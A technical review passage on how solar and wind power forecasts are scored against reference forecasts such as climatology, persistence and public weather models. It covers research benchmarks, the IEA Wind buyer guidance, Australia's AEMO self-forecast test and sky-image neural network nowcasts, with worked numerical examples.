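Le Gal La Salle and colleagues compared these references at 20 sites using three-hourly data. They also scored day-ahead ECMWF ensembles that they had corrected with quantile regression. The table gives CRPS in W/m² at four of the sites, and the skill of the corrected forecast.

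| Site | Corrected forecast | Overall climatology | Complete history | CSD-CLIM | Skill against overall climatology | Skill against complete history | Skill against CSD-CLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert Rock, Nevada | 25.6 | 175.0 | 35.6 | 34.6 | 85% | 28% | 26% |
| Payerne, Switzerland | 40.6 | 143.4 | 64.8 | 58.3 | 72% | 37% | 30% |
| Fouillole, Guadeloupe | 77.9 | 140.1 | 77.4 | 76.2 | 44% | −1% | −2% |
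| Tenerife | 40.9 | 199.6 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 80% | −16% | −16% |

At Tenerife, a forecast that is less accurate than a table of past measurements still has a skill of 80% when the reference is the overall climatology. Nearly all of that skill comes from distinguishing day from night.

Of the two better references, CSD-CLIM was slightly more accurate, by 1% to 5% at most sites and 10% at Payerne. The published scores for Adelaide give a difference of 20%, but their published components give only 3%, so the larger figure is probably due to a misprint.

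Those components split the CRPS into three parts:

CRPS = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is a penalty for probabilities that don't match the observed frequencies, resolution measures how well the forecast separates different situations, and uncertainty depends only on the observations. The complete-history reference had slightly better resolution than CSD-CLIM, but its reliability penalty was 4 to 10 W/m², compared with about 0.1 W/m² for CSD-CLIM. CSD-CLIM's penalty is so low partly because the shortcut formula uses the same measurements to build the distribution and to score it. A reference built on one year and scored on the next would have a larger penalty.

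Le Gal La Salle and colleagues also wanted a reference whose score reflects how hard a site is to forecast. Across the 20 sites, the scores of the corrected ECMWF forecasts had an R² of 0.63 with the scores of CSD-CLIM, 0.56 with those of the complete-history reference and 0.06 with those of the overall climatology. CSD-CLIM's score at four test sites varied by at most 7% over three separate three-year periods.

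They argue that zero skill should represent the best possible use of past observations. Neither of their preferred references meets that standard at short horizons, because both ignore the special value of the most recent observation. They reject the persistence ensemble because its score depends on its settings. A Markov chain also uses the most recent observation, but its score changes with the horizon. A reference can't both have a fixed score and make the best use of past observations.

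Gneiting and colleagues proposed a reference that needs no bins. It uses isotonic distributional regression to estimate a separate distribution for each value of clear-sky irradiance, with the constraint that a higher clear-sky value never makes high irradiance less likely. It has no settings to tune and is guaranteed to score at least as well as CSD-CLIM on the data used to fit it, though not on new data. The team left a direct comparison with the two older references to later work.

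They trained it on SURFRAD data from 2017 to 2019 and tested it on 2020. At the seven stations, its hourly CRPS was between 4% below and 6% above that of the complete-history reference in Doubleday and colleagues' 2018 data. The scores match closely even though the methods, years and daylight filters all differ, which supports the idea that different historical references give nearly the same score at a given site.

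Against this reference, three methods that correct ECMWF's day-ahead forecasts had CRPS skills at Bondville of 32% (the analogue ensemble), 37%, and 39% (a neural network). Gneiting and colleagues also tried the same isotonic regression with the ECMWF irradiance forecast as a second input, and it performed about as well as the analogue ensemble. Against this second regression, the analogue ensemble would therefore have a skill near zero, and the neural network would have about 10%.

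Skill also differs between parts of the distribution. The pinball loss scores a single quantile. For the 92% quantile, which the outcome should exceed one time in twelve, each W/m² by which the outcome exceeds the forecast adds 11/12 W/m² to the loss, and each W/m² by which it falls short adds 1/12. The analogue ensemble had a higher loss at this quantile than the reference at three of the seven stations. At Desert Rock its loss was 6.6 W/m² and the reference's was 6.1, although its CRPS skill there was 17%. The clear-sky model already supplies the upper limit on irradiance, so a weather forecast adds little in the upper tail. It adds more in the lower tail, where clouds determine the outcome and where a power shortage would begin.

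### The European comparison of 2024

In a 2024 study by Lauret and colleagues, experts in the International Energy Agency's photovoltaic programme used CSD-CLIM as the common reference. Five research groups forecast 15-minute irradiance up to six hours ahead at eight European sites, training their methods on data from 2017 and testing them on data from 2018.

The table shows the average skill against CSD-CLIM, except in the last two columns, where the reference is the simplest entry. That entry is an autoregressive model from the University of La Réunion that uses only ground measurements and also forecasts its own error variance.

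| Method and data | Against CSD-CLIM, up to 2 hours | Against CSD-CLIM, over 2 to 6 hours | Against autoregressive model, up to 2 hours | Against autoregressive model, over 2 to 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model, ground data | 33% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloud motion, satellite data | 35% | – | 3% | – |
| Quantile regression forest, ground data | 41% | 16% | 12% | 9% |
| Linear quantile regression, ground and satellite data | 43% | 16% | 15% | 9% |
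| Analogue ensemble, blended forecast | 47% | 32% | 20% | 26% |

The analogue ensemble seems to have its largest advantage over CSD-CLIM in the first two hours. Its advantage over the autoregressive model is larger at longer horizons, when its weather forecast matters most. Skill measured against CSD-CLIM includes the benefit every method gets from knowing the current sky. Using the autoregressive model as the reference removes most of that benefit from the score.

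The analogue ensemble used a blend of persistence, satellite and ECMWF forecasts as input. To find out whether the blend or the statistical method explained its lead, Lauret and colleagues fed the same blend to the other methods. The skill of La Réunion's error model rose from 33% to 42% up to two hours ahead and from 8% to 27% beyond that. A quantile regression forest with the blend matched the analogue ensemble, so better input data explained most of the lead.

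The reference was still hard to beat in sunny places. At Plataforma Solar in southern Spain, it was more accurate than La Réunion's model from one hour ahead, and more accurate than the two quantile regression methods at two hours.

### Forecasts for several hours or places together

The CRPS evaluates each hour separately, but a battery operator also needs to know whether cloudy hours will occur together. Suppose a plant will deliver either 0 or 100 kWh in each of the next two hours, with equal chances. If the hours are independent, the chance of no energy at all is 25%. If the same bank of cloud covers both hours, it is 50%. Each hour has the same distribution in both cases, and therefore the same CRPS.

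van der Meer (2021), in *A benchmark for multivariate probabilistic solar irradiance forecasts*, noted that no reference existed for such joint forecasts and extended the complete-history ensemble to supply one. The evaluator fixes the time of issue and the horizon, and then draws sets of clear-sky index values that occurred together in the past. Each member is a whole trajectory, so it keeps the links between hours or between sites.

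One of the scores van der Meer used, the energy score, is computed like the ensemble shortcut for the CRPS, but with distances between whole trajectories. In the battery example, if both hours turn out to be 0, a reference with the two linked trajectories, (0, 0) and (100, 100), has an energy score of 35.4. A reference that treats the hours as independent has four possible trajectories and a score of 42.7. A forecaster who knew only that cloudy hours come together would therefore have a skill of 17% against the independent reference, despite having no better information about either hour. Against van der Meer's reference, a forecaster gains no skill from knowing this historical link. That reference was generally calibrated, and its trajectories were consistent by the energy score and by the variogram score, which checks the differences between pairs of hours or sites.

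### Distributions for wind power

Wind forecasters can build both basic references without a clear-sky model. The climatological distribution consists of all past outputs, or only those for the same month and hour where a daily or seasonal cycle matters. The formula for UNC gives its score directly. If a 1,000 kW farm's output is spread evenly between zero and full power, this distribution's CRPS is 167 kW, a third below the MAE of always forecasting half of capacity.

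A persistence-based distribution adds past changes in output over the forecast horizon to the latest measured output. If output is 400 kW and the recorded four-hour changes include −150, 0 and +200 kW, the distribution's members include 250, 400 and 600 kW. For a normally distributed series, the earlier RMSE comparisons between persistence, climatology and the combined reference also hold for the CRPS of the corresponding distributions.

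Adding past changes in output to the current value can give a poor reference because output must stay between zero and capacity. A farm near its capacity at 950 kW can't gain another 200 kW, so pooling changes from all output levels would make its reference distribution too wide and too easy to beat. The evaluator can pool only changes from past hours with similar output, but this adds another setting to report.

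The Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014 required forecasts of distributions, whereas the 2012 competition required single values. Entrants in the wind and solar tracks submitted 99 quantiles for each hour, and the organisers averaged the pinball loss over them. Twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels equals the CRPS, so ranking entrants by the organisers' average is close to ranking them by CRPS.

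More recent wind studies often compare a new method with strong existing ones. In *Seamless short- to mid-term probabilistic wind power forecasting*, Dantas and Browell (2025) tested forecasts for 6 to 162 hours ahead with five years of data from 73 wind farms in Great Britain. They compared their method with leading methods based on a single weather forecast or on an ensemble. The comparison isolates the value of treating errors in the weather forecast separately from errors in converting weather into power. Conversion errors mattered more at short horizons and weather errors at long ones, and this change usually came sooner for offshore farms. A reference built only from past output could not separate these errors, because it uses neither a weather forecast nor a model of the turbines.

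## References in forecast trials and grid rules, 2018 to 2026

Buyers and grid operators also compare new forecasts with strong existing ones. They want to know whether a forecast is better than the one already in use or one available for free, while researchers want to know how much a method adds to what anyone could do with past measurements. Messner and colleagues therefore advised scoring a replacement against the current system.

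### The forecast a buyer already has

A test on the Danish coast shows how much the answer can differ. *IEA Wind Recommended Practice for the Implementation of Renewable Forecasting Solutions* (Möhrlen, Zack and colleagues, 2024) compares two ensemble forecasts of wind speed at a weather station near Assens, one from an operational system with grid cells 15 km wide and the other from a test version with 5 km cells. The table gives the CRPS in metres per second and the skill calculated from it.

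| Hours ahead | Reference | Running system | Test version | Test version's skill against reference | Test version's skill against running system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 11 | 1.664 | 1.159 | 1.140 | 31.5% | 1.6% |
| 0 to 48 | 1.664 | 1.093 | 1.124 | 32.5% | −2.8% |

The reference has the same score in both rows, so it was probably a climatology, because the error of persistence would have changed with the horizon. The test version looks much better than this reference at any horizon. It is slightly better than the running system for the first half-day, when the finer grid's detailed coastline helps, but worse over the full two days. A buyer who trades mainly in the day-ahead market would have no reason to switch.

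A buyer with several providers needs another reference, the combination of the forecasts it already buys. Möhrlen, Zack and Lerner (2019), in *Recommended Practices for Selecting Renewable Power Forecasting Solutions*, advise such buyers that an extra provider's own error matters less than how closely its errors follow those of the others. Suppose the current forecast has an RMSE of 10% of capacity, a new one has an RMSE of 11%, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The plain average of the two has an RMSE of 9.1%, which is 9% lower than the current forecast's. If the new forecast instead has an RMSE of 9.5% but an error correlation of 0.98, the average has an RMSE of 9.7%, which is only 3% lower.

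### The Solar Forecast Arbiter

The Solar Forecast Arbiter, an open-source platform for evaluating solar forecasts, provides reference forecasts for researchers and buyers. The US Department of Energy funded it through its Solar Forecasting 2 programme, in which one of eight teams built the platform and the other seven could use it to evaluate their forecasts. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, now runs it.

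In *Benchmark Solar Power Forecasts*, Holmgren, Lorenzo and colleagues write that the builders wanted a reference that was available throughout the United States, free or easy to implement, useful to both providers and users, and acceptable to the people involved. For the funded teams, they suggested that the method should also represent the state of the art and have been published before the programme began in July 2018. These conditions can conflict, because an advanced weather model is easy to run only for someone with a high-performance computer. One stakeholder proposed that a method should count as "easily implemented" if a researcher can download and run it as a Python package within 30 minutes.

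The Arbiter runs different reference forecasts at different horizons. The hours below follow the settings EPRI gives for Table Mountain, a measuring station in Colorado.

| Forecast | Hours ahead | Built-in reference |
|---|---|---|
| Single value, short horizon | 5, 15 or 60 minutes | Persistence, plain or clear-sky |
| Single value, same day | 1 to 7 | HRRR and RAP, two US weather models updated often |
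| Single value, current day | 1 to 25 | NAM, a North American weather model |
| Single value, next day | 24 to 48 | GFS, the US global weather model |
| Probabilistic, short horizon | 1 | Persistence ensemble |
| Probabilistic, next day | Day ahead | GEFS, the ensemble version of GFS |

The platform also produces day-ahead persistence forecasts. For net load, which it defines as demand minus the output of customers' own solar panels, it can repeat the value from a week earlier, so the forecast for a Sunday uses the previous Sunday's value.

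The persistence forecasts average the latest measurements over a period equal to the length of the forecast, up to one hour. A 15-minute forecast uses the last 15 minutes. Fixing the period removes a choice that can greatly affect measured skill. In the Uruguayan and Brazilian data, using a different averaging period changed a model's skill at 30 minutes from 10% to 4%.

The built-in list includes neither climatology nor the combined reference that the group of 33 solar researchers recommended in 2020. The omission matters little up to an hour ahead, because persistence is usually almost as accurate as the combined reference over that period. At longer horizons, users would have to upload the combined reference to get skill scores comparable with the research literature.

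Users can upload any forecast for a site in the Arbiter's database and mark it as the reference in an evaluation report. EPRI gives two reasons for allowing this: a team improving a weather model needs to compare the new version with the old one, and a forecast user may want to compare a new vendor with its current one. Holmgren and colleagues recognised that someone would need to decide when users may supply a reference and when they should use a standard one. Without a rule, a vendor could choose a weak reference and truthfully report a high skill. EPRI leaves the choice to the user and encourages uploaders to record details such as a weather model's grid spacing.

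### Public weather forecasts as a reference

A weather forecast is usually a stronger day-ahead reference than climatology because it contains information about the coming day. According to the formula behind Mayer and Yang's potential skill, a forecast with corrected bias and scale has an RMSE of s√(1 − ρ²), where s is the RMSE of climatology and ρ is the correlation between forecast and measured departures from climatology.

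A free public forecast with a correlation of 0.7 would have an RMSE of 0.71s, and a commercial forecast with a correlation of 0.8 would have an RMSE of 0.60s. The commercial forecast's skill is 40% against climatology but 16% against the public forecast. The buyer could have got 0.29s of the 0.40s improvement on climatology from the free forecast. Many vendors start from the same public weather model, and scoring them against climatology credits them with the weather service's work.

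At the solar plant in Porto, a linear regression on irradiance from a weather model had an RMSE 19% lower than that of climatology.

Public forecasts rarely arrive in a form that an evaluator can score directly. For most of the US models, the Arbiter calculates irradiance from the forecast cloud cover, using the formula

irradiance = (0.35 + 0.65 × (1 − C)) × I_clear

where C is the share of the sky covered by cloud and I_clear is the clear-sky irradiance. If clear-sky irradiance is 800 W/m² and the model forecasts 60% cloud cover, the irradiance forecast is 0.61 × 800, or 488 W/m². Software then converts irradiance into power using the plant's specifications.

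The formula does not distinguish between thin and thick cloud. Even with complete cloud cover it never gives less than 35% of clear-sky irradiance, so it will be too high under heavy storm cloud, when the real share may be 10% or 20%. When Holmgren and colleagues calculated power from three-hourly cloud forecasts, converting to power before interpolating gave much more output around sunrise and sunset than interpolating the cloud cover first. The Arbiter therefore interpolates the cloud cover to five-minute steps and averages the power afterwards.

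An uncorrected forecast can lose its advantage over climatology. If its values vary as much as the measurements do, and it has a constant bias of b, then

MSE = 2s²(1 − ρ) + b²

With ρ at 0.7 and no bias, the RMSE is 0.77s. A bias of 0.63s raises it to the RMSE of climatology. If ρ is below 0.5, the forecast is worse than climatology even without bias. This may explain why uncorrected GFS forecasts were less accurate than day-ahead persistence in China, and why the uncorrected European ensemble was less accurate than a table of past measurements at Desert Rock.

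A small gain over a public forecast may come from correction alone. In the example, a vendor who only rescales the unbiased public forecast reduces its RMSE from 0.77s to 0.71s, a skill of 8%. A buyer with a year of plant data could do the same with a simple regression. The corrected public forecast is therefore the stricter reference, although it requires a training record and decisions about how to fit the correction.

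A weather-model reference also changes when the weather service upgrades the model. A vendor whose error stays the same will show less skill after an upgrade, so scores from different years are not directly comparable. Climatology estimated from a fixed set of years does not have this problem, so it is the better reference for following one forecast over many years. The weather model is better for deciding whether to pay for a forecast now.

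### The IEA Wind recommended practice

IEA Wind, the International Energy Agency's research programme on wind energy, has published the most detailed guidance for buyers, the *Recommended Practice on Renewable Energy Forecast Solution Selection*. According to the current second edition, published in 2022, the main changes from the 2019 edition were guidance on probabilistic forecasts, standard data formats and worked examples. The second edition also added a part on measurements.

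The guidance uses "benchmark" differently from most papers on forecast skill. It defines a benchmark as an exercise to determine the quality of forecasting systems or methods, and a trial as an exercise to test operational forecast services. A provider that won a benchmark in this sense has beaten other providers but may never have been compared with persistence.

*Recommended Practices for Selecting Renewable Power Forecasting Solutions* (Möhrlen, Zack and colleagues, 2019) gives only brief advice on references. Its minimum procedures include "improvement scores relative to a relevant reference forecast", but it does not prescribe a method there and refers readers to the 2005 wind protocol for details. Most of its advice concerns whether a trial is representative, whether differences in the results are larger than chance would produce, and whether the error measure matches the user's problem.

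Möhrlen, Giebel and Zack (2023), in *Introduction to IEA Wind's Recommended Practice for the Implementation of Renewable Energy*, call the last of these the most frequent mistake. They warn that an accuracy test may give a good solution for "someone else's problem". IEA Wind (2021) describes a case from the island of Hawaii. To set reserves, the grid operator needed to know how widely solar output would vary between 10:00 and 14:00. Forecasts up to four hours ahead had an MAE of 4% of capacity over that period, 15% lower than that of clear-sky persistence, but they had no skill at predicting days of high variability.

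The 15% was correct, but it did not answer the operator's question. To answer it, an evaluator would forecast the range of output directly and compare that forecast with a reference for the range, such as the previous day's range or the month's average range.

Sudden changes in output, called ramps, cause a similar difficulty. In an example from the 2019 guidance, a forecast that got a ramp's size and speed right but its timing wrong had an MAE of 0.08 of capacity, compared with 0.05 for a forecast that got the speed wrong. Average error measures favour smooth forecasts such as the combined reference.

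For ramps, the guidance recommends counting events instead, with measures such as the critical success index. This is the number of correctly forecast events divided by the number of events that were forecast, observed or both. A persistence forecast never contains a ramp, so it always scores zero and is useless as a reference. If ramps occur in 10% of hours, forecasting a ramp every hour scores 10%. Against that reference, a forecast with an index of 25% has a skill of (0.25 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 17%.

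### Rules for a fair trial

The 2019 guidance recommends a trial of at least three months and ideally a year. The minimum comes from a rule of thumb that a sample needs about 30 independent cases. Weather stays similar for three or four days at a time, so collecting them takes 90 to 120 days. The second edition stresses the variety of the sample as well as its length, and advises running a live trial in several periods at different times of year.

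All providers should forecast the same dates, and the organiser should enforce the delivery times. Möhrlen and colleagues write that late deliveries, which let a provider use newer data, are not that uncommon where the rules allow them. A provider can also improve its score by skipping difficult days. If errors are four times as large as usual in 5% of hours, leaving those hours out reduces the RMSE by 24%.

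Under the guidance, organisers should drop an hour for every provider if any provider's forecast is missing, as Messner and colleagues also recommend. But this removes the difficult hours from everyone's score, including the reference's. Organisers still need to penalise missing forecasts, or the trial will provide little evidence about performance on the days when a buyer most needs help.

Evaluators can get different scores from the same data because they treat missing values and suspect measurements differently. IEA Wind's experts have published software for this reason. An evaluator should run the reference through the same software, with the same exclusions, as the forecasts under test.

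For a single plant or a portfolio below 100 MW, a trial with many providers can easily cost more than a year's forecasts. The 2019 guidance recommends choosing a provider by its methods and experience instead, and using a contract that rewards accuracy and makes it easy to change provider. The buyer has to decide whether to set the target for the reward as a fixed error or relative to a reference forecast.

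### Australia's test for five-minute forecasts

In Australia, the grid operator chooses which forecast to use by comparing forecasts with a reference. AEMO, which runs the national electricity market, needs a forecast of how much each large wind and solar plant could produce five minutes ahead. Its dispatch software uses this forecast to set how much the plant should generate, which affects how much the plant can sell. AEMO produces its own forecasts, but since the end of 2018 it has also had a procedure for accepting forecasts from plant owners.

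AEMO's *Semi-Scheduled Generation Dispatch Self-Forecast* (2023) requires the owner's forecast to have an MAE and RMSE no higher than those of AEMO's own forecast. This is equivalent to a skill of at least zero on both measures, with AEMO's forecast as the reference. AEMO wants assurance that replacing its forecast with the owner's will not make dispatch materially worse, and a comparison with persistence could not provide it. A 2018 consultation document of the same title treated the choice of benchmark, the pass threshold and the test length as separate questions.

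Requiring both measures makes the test stricter than it looks. In the earlier example of a clear sky that may cloud over, if AEMO forecast the mean and an owner forecast the median, the owner's MAE would be 29% lower than AEMO's. The owner would still fail because its RMSE would be higher.

AEMO first tests a forecast after at least eight weeks of submissions. If the forecast fails, AEMO repeats the test each week with a longer record, up to 16 weeks. The owner must have delivered forecasts for at least 95% of the five-minute intervals, no later than ten seconds before each interval begins. At least 60% of the intervals must also be usable for scoring. When AEMO holds a plant below its possible output, that possible output can't be measured, so those intervals are usable only if the plant supplies a good estimate of it.

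Eight weeks is shorter than IEA Wind's minimum of three months and, by the guidance's rule of thumb, contains only 14 to 19 independent weather periods. It may still be long enough to test forecasts five minutes ahead, because these depend more on brief fluctuations, and many of those occur in eight weeks.

After acceptance, AEMO tests the forecast every week over the previous one, four and eight weeks. If the forecast fails in all three periods, AEMO suppresses it and uses its own forecast until the next weekly test.

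Chance affects which forecasts AEMO suppresses. If the two forecasts are equally accurate, the weekly differences between them are independent and normally distributed, and MAE and RMSE always agree, the owner's forecast would pass 74% of the weekly tests, so AEMO would suppress it about one week in four. A slightly worse forecast, with an average weekly disadvantage of half the standard deviation of the weekly differences, would still pass the one-week test 31% of the time. *Delving deeper into dispatch availability self-forecasting performance*, an article on the Australian electricity market website WattClarity, shows forecasts changing status on Tuesdays, when the weekly results take effect. In one week AEMO restored the forecasts of two wind farms at Lake Bonney in South Australia.

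The reference can also improve. On 23 November 2022 AEMO replaced forecasts from a European vendor with ones it had developed itself. According to WattClarity, AEMO paused new suppressions of owners' forecasts that failed the weekly test, and the pause was due to end in late February 2023. An owner whose MAE stayed at 2.0 MW would pass while AEMO's MAE was 2.1 MW and fail once AEMO's fell to 1.9 MW. This result is right for the operator, which now has a better forecast available, but misleading as a measure of the owner's progress.

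When AEMO's system has no forecast for an interval, the procedure can still fall back on persistence, using the plant's output at the start of the interval as the reference.

### Accuracy limits without a reference

A grid rule or contract can also limit the error directly, as a share of the plant's capacity. The 2019 IEA Wind guidance describes such a criterion, which requires errors to stay below a given size for a given share of the time. In an example it cites from the 2005 protocol, errors were below 7.5% of capacity 68% of the time one hour ahead, but only 24% of the time a day ahead. A limit that suits one horizon would therefore be far too strict or too lenient at the other.

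The same problem arises between sites. Suppose a rule caps day-ahead RMSE at 15% of capacity, and two wind farms submit forecasts.

| Farm | Standard deviation of output | Forecast submitted | RMSE | Skill against climatology | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheltered | 14% | Average output, every hour | 14% | 0% | Passes |
| Exposed | 30% | Weather-based forecast | 16.5% | 45% | Fails |

The sheltered farm passes without forecasting anything. The exposed farm would need a skill of 50% against climatology to meet the same limit.

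Large portfolios have an advantage too, because errors at different farms partly cancel. If forecasts for four equal farms each have an RMSE of 15% of capacity and the correlation between their errors is 0.3, the forecast of their combined output has an RMSE of 10.3% of total capacity. An owner allowed to submit one forecast for all four would meet a 12% limit that none of the farms could meet alone.

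A capacity limit still makes sense for a grid operator that wants to recover the cost of errors, because the operator has to balance megawatts. The exposed farm's 16.5% error requires more reserve than the sheltered farm's 14%, however good the forecast was. The limit is a poor way to judge forecasters or encourage better forecasts, because the sheltered farm has no reason to improve. A rule requiring an RMSE of at most 70% of climatology's would set the limits at 9.8% for the sheltered farm and 21% for the exposed one. Both farms would then need a real forecast, although the rule would still be easier to meet where weather models work well.

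Draxl, Giebel and Möhrlen (2025), in *Forecasting for the Weather Driven Energy System*, report that IEA Wind's experts are helping the International Electrotechnical Commission write TS 63531, a specification for evaluating renewable energy forecasts. It aims partly to make forecast errors comparable between countries and providers. If it compares errors only as shares of capacity, providers in calm regions will tend to score better. Reporting the error of a reference forecast for the same hours would let readers correct for this.

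## Nowcasts and machine-learning forecasts against simple references, 2018 to 2026

AEMO's test covers forecasts five minutes ahead, where simple methods are hardest to improve on. Neural networks that use cloud images can now outperform clear-sky persistence even at such short horizons. They can have lower error without forecasting the clouds' movement, and a skill score can't show whether they do.

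### Why persistence is strong a few minutes ahead

*ECLIPSE* (Paletta, Hu and colleagues, 2021) compares four neural networks with clear-sky persistence, which carries the latest clear-sky index forward. The networks forecast irradiance up to ten minutes ahead from photographs of the whole sky, taken every two minutes at the SIRTA observatory near Paris. The training images came from 2017 and 2018, and the test images from odd-numbered days of 2019. ECLIPSE is also the name of the researchers' own network. The RMSEs are in W/m².

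| Forecast | RMSE, 2 minutes | RMSE, 10 minutes | Skill, 2 minutes | Skill, 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-sky persistence | 93.3 | 143.6 | 0% | 0% |
| ConvLSTM | 95.6 | 115.7 | −2.5% | 19.4% |
| TimeSFormer | 93.1 | 115.2 | 0.2% | 19.8% |
| PhyDNet | 87.7 | 112.3 | 6.0% | 21.8% |
| ECLIPSE | 83.8 | 109.1 | 10.2% | 24.0% |

Persistence starts from a measurement of the current irradiance. These networks had only photographs, so they had to estimate both the current irradiance and its change, and errors in the first estimate affect even the shortest forecasts. Suppose a network removes 40% of persistence's mean square error but adds an independent error of 60 W/m² from estimating the current irradiance. Its RMSE would be 94 W/m² at two minutes, slightly worse than persistence, and 126 W/m² at ten minutes, a skill of 12%.

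When the networks also received past irradiance as an extra image layer, ECLIPSE's skill rose from 10.2% to 17.6% at two minutes, but only from 24.0% to 25.2% at ten minutes. Much of the networks' difficulty at two minutes therefore came from lacking information that the reference already used.

### Cameras, satellites and lidar

A sky camera records individual clouds near the site, and researchers use it for forecasts up to about 20 or 30 minutes ahead. A geostationary satellite produces an image every 5 to 15 minutes with pixels about 1 km wide, so it cannot resolve small clouds but covers a much larger area. A typical satellite image window is a square 256 km wide around the site. A cloud moving at 10 m/s would take about three and a half hours to travel from the edge of the window to the centre.

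Paletta, Arbod and Lasenby (2022), in *Omnivision forecasting*, fed sky and satellite images to one network and forecast irradiance 10 to 60 minutes ahead. Using both improved the forecasts from about 25 minutes ahead and in clear weather. They also set aside five clear, five broken-cloud and five overcast days to score separately, because the many small changes in an ordinary test set can hide a model's errors during sudden changes.

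A wind lidar has a similar role at a wind farm. It measures the wind speed upstream by sending out laser light and detecting the light that airborne particles scatter back. If it can measure 5 km upstream and the wind blows at 10 m/s, the measured air reaches the turbines in about eight minutes. At 20 m/s it takes about four minutes, so in the strongest winds a five-minute forecast would have no direct measurement of the arriving air.

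Evaluators can score all three kinds of nowcast against persistence with the usual skill formula. If a lidar returns no signal in fog and the evaluator drops those times, the score will not measure how the system performs in fog.

### Eleven sites under the same rules

The networks in *SolarBench* used the same test days, inputs and horizons at 11 sites in seven countries. Each forecast covered a five-minute average 10 to 120 minutes ahead. One network used sky photographs, another added satellite images, and a third, a vision transformer, split each photograph into patches. A much smaller network used only past measurements.

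The three image-based networks had median skills of about 10% to 20% against clear-sky persistence and usually differed from one another by only 3 to 6 percentage points. Adding satellite images did not consistently help. The small network performed relatively worse as the horizon grew.

The small network is a poor substitute for the combined reference. It received past irradiance but no clear-sky values for the target time, so it could not correct for the sun's movement. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how much images add beyond what a weighted average of clear-sky indices would have achieved.

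The strength of persistence as a reference depended on cloud type. Cases were sorted by eye, from photographs taken before each forecast, into clear, thin cloud, thick cloud and patchy cloud. Persistence errors were usually low under clear skies and thin cloud, higher under thick cloud and highest under patchy cloud, but at Nottingham they were higher under thick cloud than under patchy cloud.

Patchy hours can dominate a site's score even when they are rare. Suppose persistence has an RMSE of 40 W/m² in clear hours and 200 W/m² in patchy ones, and a network matches it in clear hours but cuts the patchy error to 160 W/m². If a tenth of the hours are patchy, they account for 74% of persistence's squared error, and the network's overall skill is 14%. If half the hours are patchy, its skill is 19%, although its RMSE in clear hours and in patchy hours is unchanged.

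A network also needs local data before it can outperform persistence. The transformer typically needed about six months of observations to match persistence and a year to outperform it consistently. It needed more data at predictable sites such as Paris, where persistence was already accurate. For two solar plants, training first on irradiance from other sites more than halved the local data needed.

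### A "very smart persistence"

Paletta, Arbod and Lasenby (2021), in *Benchmarking of Deep Learning Irradiance Forecasting Models from Sky Images*, found that networks could score well while reacting to changes that had already happened. They trained four common designs on 35,000 samples from 2017 at SIRTA, tuned them on 2018 and tested them on 10,000 samples from 2019. The networks received both images and past irradiance. The table gives their results for forecasts ten minutes ahead, with the networks trained to minimise squared error.

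| Forecast | RMSE skill | MAE skill | Total time distortion | Balance of late and early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-sky persistence | 0% | 0% | 7.8% | 0.79 |
| CNN | 18.1% | −3.7% | 10.5% | 0.34 |
| CNN with LSTM | 19.2% | 3.1% | 10.0% | 0.34 |
| 3D-CNN | 19.7% | 5.8% | 9.4% | 0.49 |
| ConvLSTM | 20.4% | 6.2% | 9.8% | 0.64 |

The last two columns measure timing. A balance of 1 means all the misalignment is late, and −1 means it is all early. All four networks were late overall. In one morning's record, they forecast a peak about ten minutes after it occurred, as persistence did. The camera had often recorded the cloud that was about to cover the sun, but the forecast did not fall until the measured irradiance had fallen.

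Paletta and colleagues concluded that the networks often behaved like a "very smart persistence" model. The networks' forecasts matched the timing of persistence but avoided its largest errors by predicting intermediate values.

If clouds make irradiance alternate between 800 and 300 W/m² every ten minutes, a ten-minute persistence forecast is always wrong by 500 W/m². A constant forecast of 550 W/m² is always wrong by 250 W/m², so its skill relative to persistence is 50%, although it predicts none of the swings. The Paris researchers found a similar period in their data, when the persistence forecast was high whenever the measured irradiance was low.

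If the two values instead occur at random with equal probability, persistence is right half the time, with an RMSE of 354 W/m² and an MAE of 250 W/m². The constant forecast has an RMSE and an MAE of 250 W/m², so its RMSE skill is 29% and its MAE skill is zero. The same effect probably explains why the networks' MAE skills were so much smaller than their RMSE skills. Averaging also worsened the forecasts in sunny spells. In one 40-minute period, the networks forecast at least 200 W/m² less than persistence although the sun was in a cloud-free part of the sky.

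A fitted linear reference would have shown how much of the skill came from averaging alone. In ten-minute data from Uruguay and southern Brazil, the regression that Marchesoni-Acland and Alonso-Suárez fitted to the last five clear-sky indices had a skill of 7.4% against clear-sky persistence ten minutes ahead. If a regression did equally well at SIRTA, the best network's skill would fall from 20.4% to 14% when measured against it. The regression might do better there, because the Paris measurements were one-minute averages and contained more brief fluctuations for it to smooth.

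The remaining 14% would still not prove that the network followed the clouds, because a network can detect a patchy sky from a single photograph and move its forecast closer to the average. In *ECLIPSE*, Paletta and colleagues cite an earlier network that had a skill of 25% for irradiance averaged over 10 to 20 minutes ahead, using just one image, which shows the clouds' position but not their motion.

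The amount of training data affected skill more than network design did. The average skill of the four networks rose from about 14% with 5,000 training samples to nearly 20% with 35,000, while the spread between designs with 35,000 samples was about 2 percentage points. A second year of training images raised the best skill to 22.7%.

### Tests of timing and sudden changes

The time distortion index in the table comes from dynamic time warping. The method stretches and compresses the time axis of the forecast until it matches the measurements as closely as possible. The index is the amount of stretching as a share of the maximum, and researchers can divide it into a late part and an early part. The balance is

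balance = 2 × late part / total − 1

The balance can mislead when reported alone. In the *ECLIPSE* test ten minutes ahead, persistence had a distortion of 8.4%, all of it late. ConvLSTM had 8.1% late and 5.9% early, so its balance was 0.16, close to the ideal of zero, although it was hardly less late than persistence and had added early errors. ECLIPSE had less distortion than ConvLSTM in both directions, with 7.5% late and 4.4% early, but its balance was further from zero, at 0.26. Evaluators should therefore report the late and early parts separately.

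By this measure ECLIPSE reduced the delay of persistence by about a tenth. It also forecasts maps of clouds, sky and sun, and without this second task its skill ten minutes ahead fell from 24.0% to 21.7%. Changing the images helped more: in *SPIN*, Paletta and colleagues redrew each photograph in polar coordinates around the sun, because a cloud covering the sun has much the same effect whichever side it comes from. With this change and some extra training variations, the same network's skill rose from 8.4% to 23.1% at two minutes and from 24.5% to 30.9% at ten minutes.

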